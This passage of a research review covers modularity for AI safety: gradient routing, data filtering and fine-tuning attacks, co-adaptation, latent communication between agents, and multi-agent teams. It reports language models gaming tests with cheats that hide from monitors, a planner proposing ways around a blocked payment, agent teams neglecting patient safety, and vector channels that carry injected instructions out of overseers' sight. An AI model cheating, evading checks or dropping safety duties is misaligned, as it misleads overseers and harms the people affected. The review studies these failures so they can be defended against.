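Filtering has improved too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less harm to the models' ability in other subjects for the same loss of medical ability. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. They also found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels with enough pre-training, which narrows routing's advantage over filtering.

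Even when medicine is hard to learn from filtered data, somebody who has medical papers may be able to teach it to the model easily. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how hard this is. It also tested a new defence, which filters out medical documents but uses some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting those documents. The table shows how many tokens from PubMed, an archive of medical papers, an attacker needed to make each model match one trained on unfiltered data.

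| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with negative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

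At the largest model size, the negative steps made the attack take 20 times as long as filtering alone did. But that model had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so the attacker needed only about 0.01% as much text as the developer. Anyone who can fine-tune the model could train on that much text. Glarou and Jaggi's defence also has no removable part, so a developer who wanted a version with medical knowledge would have to train a second model.

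The token counts here are far smaller than those for Wikipedia biology, but the two tables are not directly comparable. The unfiltered model in the PubMed test had learned from web pages, so an attacker who trains on papers may catch up with it partly by learning how papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi did not include gradient routing in their comparison, so how it would perform against their defence remains open.

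Removing knowledge from a model also does not stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. Somebody could paste in a chapter of a virology textbook and ask the model to reason from it. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering, and recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

### Removing a habit of cheating

Cloud and colleagues also made a small start on confining behaviour, as Ngo had suggested, rather than knowledge. They trained an agent to move around a grid of 25 squares and reach a diamond, not a ghost. The trainers could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance which episodes those were. Under ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could see and to go to nearby ghosts when they couldn't. With routing, the supervised episodes trained one expert for diamonds and another for ghosts,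 and the researchers then used only the diamond expert. With 5% of episodes supervised, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much supervision.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models that cheat, for example by changing the test they are supposed to pass. They added two groups of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the group to be deleted learns from it, while both groups learn from everything else. The reward is the same whether or not the monitor flags the attempt, so hiding the cheating earns the model no extra reward.

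In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could detect. When researchers penalised the flagged attempts, the model stopped cheating that way but learned another, which it used about 26% of the time. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. When the researchers used routing instead, the complete model cheated in the detectable way in up to 38% of attempts. After they deleted the removable part, cheating of every kind fell nearly to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

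This is the closest anyone has come to Ngo's proposal, but the deletion explains only part of the result. The undetectable kinds of cheating never developed in the puzzle experiment, probably because the model was already earning its reward through detectable cheating, so the deletion had none to remove. Some smaller experiments are stronger evidence, because the model in them kept using undetectable cheats throughout training and the deletion still suppressed them.

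Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work. Half the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of it. After they deleted the removable part, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained only on the honest records cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without such a prompt, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, so that comparison showed little. The researchers trained only one model per method, and they point out that users don't always want a model to ignore an instruction to cheat.

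The method can fail to preserve the useful skill or to remove the cheating. Some of the skill may end up in the neurons that the developer deletes, or the complete model may come to cheat every time, leaving no honest work to learn from. The model may also keep cheating after the deletion if what the second group learns from detected kinds of cheating doesn't carry over to undetected kinds.

### Self-repair

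A network can also make up for a missing part without any retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), named after the monster that grew new heads, describes how later layers of a language model partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. The paper illustrates this with a very small model. An early layer passes on a piece of information, x = u, a later layer adds f, and the output is

y = x + f.

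With self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u if somebody changes x. If u is 5, the output is 5 with the early layer in place and stays 5 after a researcher sets x to 0. The paper contrasts this with erasure, where f = −x, so the later layer cancels whatever the early one adds. In that case the output is 0 both before and after the removal.

Removing the early layer leaves the output unchanged in both networks, but the safety consequences are opposite. If 5 stands for a correct answer to a dangerous question, the self-repairing network still gives that answer after the removal, while the erasing network never gave it. Removing the later layer from the erasing network would raise its output from 0 to 5, so removing the wrong part can enable a capability that the part was suppressing. A developer therefore has to score the unwanted function separately from the wanted ones, as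 in the office test.

The redundancy that keeps an office assistant working after a fault could also preserve its unwanted behavior. Routing should reduce this risk because the remaining weights learn little about the target subject. But training the rest of the network to work without the reserved part may also teach it to make up for the missing knowledge when that knowledge is needed to process ordinary text.

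### Deception and frontier models

These experiments tried to confine a language, a subject, or cheating on particular kinds of task, all of which are narrower than a disposition like deception. Developers could label at least some examples of each. Deception is harder to label because successful cases look honest. If developers labeled only clumsy lies, absorption might also confine skilled ones to the removable part, as it sometimes confined undetected cheating along with detected cheating, but no one has shown this.

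Deception also draws on abilities that people want a model to have. A teacher has to work out what a pupil wrongly believes, and a fraud investigator has to see how a lie would work. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably damage others entangled with it. Ngo's scheme also requires the complete system to misbehave during training, which is harmless in an arithmetic puzzle but much less so for a capable agent with access to real accounts.

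The largest models in these tests had 5 billion parameters when trained from scratch, 8 billion in reinforcement learning, and 32 to 35 billion when the researchers started from a finished model. Roland and colleagues have not confirmed that their trends continue at frontier scale, and they expect the extra engineering may deter frontier developers. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, does not recommend heavy investment in the more speculative uses until the basic methods are more dependable.

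## Whether training preserves the boundaries between parts

Gradient routing keeps a capability in one part of a model by blocking updates that ordinary training would make. Most developers don't block these updates, so whether the boundaries in their designs last depends on how ordinary training affects them.

### The cost of a restricted interface

An interface rules out some systems. Let F be the set of all the systems a developer could build from certain components, and let M be those whose parts communicate only through the interface. Every system in M is also in F, so the lowest training loss L in M cannot be below the lowest in F:

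min L over M ≥ min L over F.

Suppose a self-driving car's perception module measures the distance to an obstacle, which may be anything from 0 to 40 metres, and the planner needs that distance. If the interface can pass only "near" or "far", the planner's best estimates are 10 and 30 metres, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is 5.8 metres. Passing the exact distance would remove the error. But "near" or "far" is enough if the planner only needs to determine whether the obstacle is within 20 metres.

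The measured loss in performance from modularity is often small. EMO scored slightly below a standard model when both used all their experts. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit experiment, accuracy rose as they allowed more connections between the modules, although the extra connections also gave the network more weights to learn with.

The inequality is also limited because it compares only the best system in each set, and training seldom finds the best one. A smaller set may be easier to search, and picking a good system from it may take less data. If an office assistant has to handle 100 kinds of invoice under 100 approval rules, a learner that treats each combination separately has 10,000 cases to learn. If the problem can be split into invoices and rules, two modules, one for each, have 200 cases to learn in total.

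Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this by training about 20,000 small models on problems that did divide. In the simplest kind, each example contained two numbers and a label, and the label determined which of several rules combined the numbers into the answer. The models came in four designs:

- A monolithic network received everything and had no modules.
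- A modular network had one module per rule, and each module computed both an answer and a confidence that set its share of the output.
- A third design chose between modules using the label alone, so the numbers could not distract it.
- In the last design, the researchers assigned one module to each rule themselves.

Given enough capacity, each design in the list can compute everything that the designs below it can. Yet the last and most restricted design performed best most often, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. Training probably failed to find good solutions that the larger networks could compute. Memorisation of a small data set does not explain their losses, because the models saw new examples at every step.

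The result is less encouraging for developers who can't specify which module should do what. The ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one only by a small margin, because end-to-end training did not divide the work correctly among the modules. When there were only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well or better.

### How co-adaptation makes a part irreplaceable

Training can also move part of one module's job into another. Suppose the car's perception module reports obstacles in the dark as 10 metres closer than they are, and the developers train it together with the planner to reduce the error in the final distance estimate. Let u be the correction that the perception module learns to add and v the correction that the planner learns to add. The loss is

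L = ½(10 − u − v)².

The gradient is −(10 − u − v) for both corrections, so they grow at the same rate and stop at 5 metres each. The final estimate is exactly right, so the training score does not show that the perception module is still wrong by 5 metres. The developers then replace that module with one that is wrong by 5 metres in the opposite direction.

| Perception module | Report for an obstacle 30 metres away | Distance the planner uses |
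|---|---|---|
| Original, before joint training | 20 m | 20 m |
| Original, after joint training | 25 m | 30 m |
| Equally accurate replacement | 35 m | 40 m |
| Perfect replacement | 30 m | 35 m |

With the equally accurate replacement, the planner brakes as if it had 40 metres, and the car may hit the obstacle. Even a perfect module makes the car drive worse, because the planner still adds 5 metres. The interface still passes a distance in metres, but the meaning of that number has changed.

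Developers can prevent this by also scoring the perception module on its own report. Adding ½λ(10 − u)² to the loss, with any positive λ, makes u = 10 and v = 0 the only solution with no error. In this example, keeping the modules separate does not reduce accuracy. However, developers need to know the correct value at the interface, which is easy for a distance but much harder for a planner's summary of a contract dispute.

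### How one module comes to do all the work

Module collapse is a different failure, in which training leaves some modules almost unused. Suppose a router is meant to divide invoices and contracts between modules A and B, but A happens to start out slightly better at reading both. The router sends A more documents. A module learns only from the documents it receives, so A improves faster and the router favours it even more. After many rounds, A reads nearly everything and B has learned very little. Switching off A would then stop work on both invoices and contracts, while switching off B would have almost no effect.

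Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case as

C = 1 − R × (share of work done by the least-used module),

where R is the number of modules. If A handles 95% of the documents and B handles 5%, C is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. A value of 0 means that the modules share the work equally. In their experiments, collapse got worse as the number of rules increased.

Load balancing spreads work across modules but doesn't ensure that they specialise, since a router that picked modules at random would also balance the load. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that balancing can even hinder specialisation.

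Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, combined balance with a requirement that each input clearly prefer one module. Their extra loss uses entropy, H, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

extra loss = average H for single inputs − H of the average over all inputs.

With two modules, sending every input to A gives an extra loss of 0 − 0 = 0. Splitting every input evenly between A and B gives 0.69 − 0.69, which is also 0. Sending half the inputs entirely to A and the other half entirely to B gives 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, so training favours this split. The extra loss doesn't determine which inputs go to which module.

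Researchers divided one layer of a small image classifier into four modules and trained it on photographs from 100 categories. The modular network's accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. Related categories, such as different kinds of dog, ended up in the same module about three times as often as chance would predict.

A control experiment also showed co-adaptation. Some networks trained with the same extra loss but kept all four modules active. Their modules developed recognisable specialities, but the networks performed poorly when the researchers ran only the preferred module for each photograph, because each module had learned to rely on the others. Switching on all the modules also lowered accuracy, from 59.4% to 36.2%, in a network with two divided layers that had trained with one active module in each.

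The results of the removal test are weaker. Removing a module from the divided layer lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on the categories it mainly handled and by 11 on the others. Removing a similar block of neurons from the ordinary network lowered accuracy by 32 and 22 points. The method halved the damage to other categories, but the gap between intended and unintended damage barely changed, at 11 points compared with 10. It did better in a later layer, where the losses were 27 and 9 points. None of these removals would let an operator switch off one function and keep the rest intact.

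### Separate functions in ordinary networks

A network with no designed modules may still develop separate functions. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for them in trained networks. They froze the weights and trained a mask that kept or deleted each one, with a penalty for every weight it kept. A mask trained only on addition problems would keep the weights the network needed for addition.

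Networks were each trained to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. They learned two nearly separate adders, whereas an engineer would write one and use it twice. When the researchers deleted the weights for the first sum, a simple feed-forward network still got 94% of the second sums right but only 20% of the first. A recurrent network got 100% of the second sums right and 2% of the first.

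This is an excellent result by the standard of the office test, since either function can be removed without much harm to the other. The duplication is a problem, though, because anyone removing addition would have to find every copy, and fixing a fault in one copy would leave it in the other. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were alike. They suggest that routing data from different places to one common component is hard to learn because the same weights have to both move the data and transform it.

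In Béna and Goodman's experiment, separate inputs also helped the modules specialise, as long as very few connections joined the modules. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports an earlier version with larger modules, in which two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were active, while the third rose more gradually.

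In the later experiments, modules specialised more when one received digits and the other letters than when both received the same input. This result and the advantage of small modules suggest that specialisation would be weak in a system like the office assistant, where large networks read the same documents and the subjects overlap. However, nobody has run this experiment at that scale.

Training may not separate a network into distinct parts even when its task divides cleanly. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things. Their neurons mixed the two unless training also penalised the information that one group of neurons shared with the other. The mixed and separated networks performed about equally well.

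### Goals that vary in modular ways

Biologists face the related puzzle of why living things have distinct organs and metabolic pathways when simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually produces tangled networks. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular. Boundaries can therefore erode without anyone trying to remove them. The pressure to add such connections isn't equally strong at every stage of training, however, and the neurons that matter most to each domain of a language model barely changed during post-training.

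In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that changing a network's goal could preserve modularity, as long as the new goal used the same sub-problems. Their networks received a grid of eight pixels as input. The goal switched between detecting whether there were objects on both the left and the right and detecting whether there was an object on either side. A network with one module for each side can adapt to the switch by changing only the final step, which combines the two answers, while a tangled network may have to change almost everywhere. In their simulations, networks under the varying goals evolved separate modules and adapted quickly to each switch. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

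Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, also obtained modular networks with varying goals, but the effect was weak when the goals changed slowly. Other researchers repeated the neural-network experiment with a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduced, and got non-modular networks whether or not the goal varied. They suspected that repeatedly switching between the same two goals favours networks tuned to that switch, which need not be modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating targets did not produce modularity in simulated gene networks at any setting, whether the whole target changed or only half of it.

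Developers could apply the same idea by swapping parts during training. In the car example, they might train the planner alternately with a perception module that reports distances 5 metres too short and one that reports them 5 metres too long. If the planner can't distinguish them, its best correction is v = 0, which would work perfectly with a perfect module. But its error with each of the two training modules is 5 metres, whereas a planner tuned to one of them would have no error with that module. Making the perception module replaceable therefore raises the training loss, as the inequality allows.

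### Costs on connections

Clune and colleagues also tested another explanation, that connections use resources, as nerve fibres use space and energy. In their simulations the goal stayed fixed, but networks with shorter total wiring had an advantage in a quarter of selections. After 25,000 generations, they compared these networks with others that had evolved for performance alone.

| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
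|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "and" became "or" | 65 | 3 |

Networks evolved with a penalty on connections scored better than those selected for performance alone, despite the extra constraint. Clune and colleagues found perfectly performing networks at every level of modularity, so selecting for performance alone did not favour modular ones. The penalty pushed the search towards simpler networks with fewer weights to adjust. The researchers accept that the best non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular one, but evolution may never find it.

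*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports that connection costs also produced hierarchies of modules, and that hierarchy helped networks adapt. Another group obtained modular designs from a connection cost when optimising the layout of computer chips. But the cost raised the modularity score, Q, even on a problem with no separate sub-problems, so a high Q does not prove that the modules have separate functions.

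This limitation matters more in networks trained by gradient descent. Rossigneux and Haroun compared their method with an existing penalty that pushes a layer's weights into predefined groups, somewhat like penalizing connections between groups. The existing penalty produced structurally separate groups and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But which group was most active revealed almost nothing about what was in the photograph. On their measure of this, which has a maximum of 1.39 for four groups, the penalty scored 0.05, the ordinary network 0.04 and their own method 0.65. Penalizing connections was enough to separate functions in about half of the tiny evolved networks, but the grouping penalty hardly did so here.

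### Self-driving cars

A conventional self-driving car passes information through a chain of modules. Perception modules turn camera, radar and laser data into a map, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this design is still the most common, although neural networks now do much of the work inside the modules. Fixed interfaces let engineers verify each module separately and upgrade it without verifying the whole car again, as long as the new version meets the module's specification.

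Some developers have nevertheless moved towards training the whole chain end to end, and two of the problems that Ullrich and colleagues describe help explain why. One is that an interface can discard something the planner needs. They compare a motorway with a queue in one lane to a street beside a school where a bus is waiting and lessons have just ended. A map of free space looks much the same for both, but a child is likely to step out between parked vehicles only on the street. Engineers could add fields for schools, the time of day and holidays, but they can't list every relevant fact in advance, whereas end-to-end training lets the network learn what to pass on.

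The other problem is that the modules' tasks depend on one another. Whether a lorry makes room depends partly on what the car does. The car tends to drive more aggressively if the prediction module accounts for the car's plan, and more passively if it doesn't. Researchers therefore increasingly let prediction and planning influence each other. This can create circular reasoning, in which the planner chooses to merge because the prediction module predicts that the lorry will brake, and the prediction module predicts braking because the car plans to merge. Ullrich and colleagues warn that verifying the modules separately reaches its limits here, since every value passed between them may be acceptable while the loop as a whole produces a bad decision.

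A fully end-to-end system has no internal interfaces where a check could catch such a mistake. Ullrich and colleagues argue that an AI component in a highly automated car must either never err or have a monitor that detects its errors and intervenes in time. A developer who trains the driving network end to end can still keep that monitor separate, as in the Simplex architecture. It is safest to leave the monitor out of joint training too, because a network trained with an emergency brake that always prevents a crash may learn to brake late if it isn't penalised when the emergency brake activates. Ullrich and colleagues reviewed existing research without comparing crash rates, so their paper can't show which design is safer on the road.

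### Agents that exchange vectors

Agents built from language models usually communicate in text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that these messages also serve as an audit log and help engineers find faults. But writing text is slow, and a sentence carries only part of what the model computed. More than fifteen methods now let agents exchange internal vectors instead.

Many of them send the key-value cache. As a language model reads, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to look up information when it processes later tokens. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, pass this cache from one model to another. A small neural network, the fuser F, converts the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's:

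new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache).

Training changes only the fuser and leaves the two models frozen. Accuracy was about 3–5% higher than with text, and answers came 2.5 times as fast on average. In one test with two very small models, a question took 0.45 seconds with the cache and 1.6 seconds with text, including the 1.3 seconds the sender took to write its message.

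The fuser makes the models harder to replace. Fu and colleagues found that the raw caches of two models lie far apart, so the receiver can't use the sender's cache until developers train a fuser for that pair. If five models all need to send to one another, developers have to train 5 × 4 = 20 fusers, and replacing one model means retraining eight. If the models exchange text instead, a new model can usually start work at once. *The Latent Space* (2026) lists, among the abilities the field is pursuing, exchange between different model families that doesn't tie their designs together.

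Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the converter by running every agent on the same model. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each of the first three feeds its final internal vector back in as its next input for up to 80 steps, then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. With no extra training, the system was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives, which included single models as well as agents that exchange text. It also produced 71–84% fewer tokens than the text-based agents and ran about four times as fast. Its advantage in accuracy over those agents was less consistent. On a set of easy science questions, switching from text to vectors changed three models' scores by +2.2, −0.3 and +0.4 percentage points. The savings in tokens and time still give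 companies a reason to switch.

The interface in this design is very wide. Zou and colleagues estimate that one vector step can convey as much as several hundred tokens, though this is a theoretical figure that rests on an assumption about how models represent ideas. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a later system with four agents that also share one model, the memory after agent i is

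Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ + what agent i read + what agent i worked out,

where + means adding new entries to the end. Each agent inherits whatever its predecessors passed on. If the planner reads a hidden instruction in a fraudulent invoice, traces of it can reach the solver in a form that people cannot read. Deleting the planner's entries from the memory would not fully remove them, because the critic and the refiner computed their own entries while using the planner's. And since all four agents have the same weights, they share the same weaknesses.

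It isn't even clear how much information the agents pass to one another. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) describes a test that gives the receiver a cache from a different question. If the score stays the same, the receiver was not using anything specific to the original question. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports that the value of such specific content differs greatly between models and tasks, and that similar overall gains can come from effects that partly cancel out. A better score is therefore poor evidence of what information passed between the agents.

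Operators can still stop agents that exchange vectors and read the requests those agents send to tools, but they lose early warning of problems. In an office assistant whose agents exchange text, a monitor might notice the planner telling another agent to use a new account number and pause the work before any payment. If the agents exchange vectors, the first readable sign of the change may be the payment record.

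## Whether separate parts stay separate in use

Freezing every model's weights would prevent training from making the parts less separate, and plain-text messages would let people read what the parts send one another. The parts would still influence one another, however, and together they might pursue a goal that none of them has individually.

### A goal that belongs to no part

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines a language model that only answers questions. It has no memory between answers and no wish to do anything in the world. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program that works as follows:

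1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that carries out the idea.
3. It runs the code.

In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, the computer would have started pursuing paperclips, and later answers might have added error handling, a shared record of results and more copies of the program. Each answer would still have come from a model that only answers questions. According to the essay, such a program is a good answer, so a model that gives very good answers will sometimes find it. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, because it could suggest calling another model instead.

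The story assumes that the generated code keeps working, although the essay concedes that it might crash. The essay's main claim doesn't depend on this assumption, and a more ordinary system illustrates the claim. Suppose the office assistant consists of a planner, an executor and a memory, and the memory contains the sentence "Pay invoice 212". A simple program passes the memory to the planner, which proposes one step. The executor carries out the step, the program adds the result to the memory, and this repeats until the memory shows that the invoice is paid. If the payment tool rejects the request, the planner receives that result and proposes a different step.

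| Change to the system | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|
| Another company's model replaces the planner | Keeps trying to pay the invoice |
| A new program replaces the executor | Keeps trying to pay the invoice |
| "Book a meeting room" replaces the sentence in the memory | Books a room |
| The program calls the planner only once | Proposes one step and stops |

Replacing the planner, the only intelligent part, does not remove the goal, because the goal is written as a sentence in a file and a program keeps calling the planner. Replacing a planner that has behaved badly may therefore achieve little if the new one reads the same memory.

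The loop also makes tests of the planner alone misleading. Suppose that when a payment is blocked, the planner proposes a way around the block 20% of the time. An evaluator who calls it once will probably see nothing wrong. If the loop calls it 20 times and each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one such proposal is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

But this kind of goal is easy to find and change. An operator can read the sentence in the memory, and can stop the system from pursuing the goal by halting the program that runs the loop, unless the executor has already started other programs that continue without it.

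### Concerns that disappear in a team

A team can also lack a concern that each member shows when working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the exercise, treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

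No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A budget of $100,000 covers treating only 14 patients and discharging the other 86, so a program that met the cost goal would miss at least half the cases. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. All nine agents used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two least capable ones. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a developer can't predict from one task how a model's teams will behave on another.

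Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harm. When they noticed harm outside their own module, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or say it was another agent's job. Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one programmer authority to change any module to meet it.

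That remedy fits poorly with modular design because it works by letting one part cross every boundary. The study covers only Anthropic's models and uses deliberately conflicting goals, so it doesn't show how often teams neglect safety in ordinary work.

### Tools, agents and services

One way to keep goals out of a system is to build only tools. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent also takes it. The short post *Tools want to become agents* argues that this limit is unstable, because the best plan from a capable tool should use the available resources well, and the AI itself is one of the most useful.

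In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will replace tools because agents are more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from the time people take to approve each action. Suppose the office assistant needs eight minutes to prepare a payment and the manager needs two to check it. A new model that works ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 minutes to 2.8, and the manager's check accounts for 71% of that. However fast the model becomes, the total can't fall below two minutes. Each improvement in the AI therefore makes it more tempting to remove the person. People also contribute less as the AI improves. Branwen writes that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games in chess tournaments for teams of people and computers.

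The argument about intelligence is that choosing actions helps a system learn and reason. An agent can decide which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. It can also choose to only give answers, as a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents.

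Drexler, who proposed comprehensive AI services, doesn't deny that people will build agents. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His reply is that combined services can do the work of a unified agent, and that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. For example, three services might rank plans A, B and C in these orders:

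- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no single goal describes the group.

The strength of this reply depends more on whether the parts share an objective than on how many parts there are. It works when the services have different objectives, as a bank, a courier and an auditor do. It is much weaker for the loop of planner, executor and memory, where every part works from the same one-sentence objective.

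The systems of 2025 and 2026 partly support both writers. Companies now sell agents that write software and search the web, as Branwen expected, and many of these agents consist of several parts, as Drexler expected. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent directs others that work in parallel, and Kimi's Agent Swarm, which divides tasks among up to 300 agents. But the lead agent gives each of the others part of the same task, and the agents are often copies of one general model. Each helper's job is still bounded, since it ends when the helper reports back.

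The arrangement of the parts can also change in use, so a diagram drawn before the work begins may not match it. *Avalon-M1* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a team of agents had only messaging tools and no assigned structure. On formal mathematics tasks, about a dozen helpers became deputies between the lead agent and the rest. On a different kind of task, the same model's team stayed flat.

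### When dividing the work pays

Developers will be more willing to keep agents separate if separation also improves performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. Single agents and teams had the same tools and matched computing budgets. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and for a team whose lead agent assigns and checks the work.

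| Task | One agent | Team with a lead agent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the materials, although every agent could already see them, and it used much of its budget on messages. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent in Minecraft, by 39% to 70%. Averaged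 over all the tasks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

Teams whose members never communicated had the lowest overall success rate of the designs tested, at 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for single agents. A program joined the team members' answers without checking them, so one agent's mistake went straight into the result.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold predicted the result correctly for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task on two of the benchmarks. But the statistical term behind it became uncertain once the analysis allowed for the small number of benchmarks, so 45% is at most a rule of thumb. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

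Newer comparisons suggest that many reported gains from agent teams come from extra computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning text for questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, a team working in sequence 37.9%, and a pair of debating agents 38.8%.

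Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the first agent knows, and M the message it passes on. The agent writes M using only C, so

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The inequality assumes that a single agent makes full use of what it knows. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the team working in sequence did clearly better than the single agent.

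Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model was allowed several attempts. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that had several attempts or a matched budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports success rates of 76.9% for a team and 75.4% for one agent, a difference that chance could easily explain. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) found no consistent advantage for automatically designed teams.

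Teams do better on long tasks where a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours for each of 12 such tasks, including writing mathematical proofs and speeding up code. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, and their best scores were 27% higher on average. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

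If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ·a_N,

where a_N is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 is 81.7. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten is 92.1. The higher average outweighs the smaller number of attempts.

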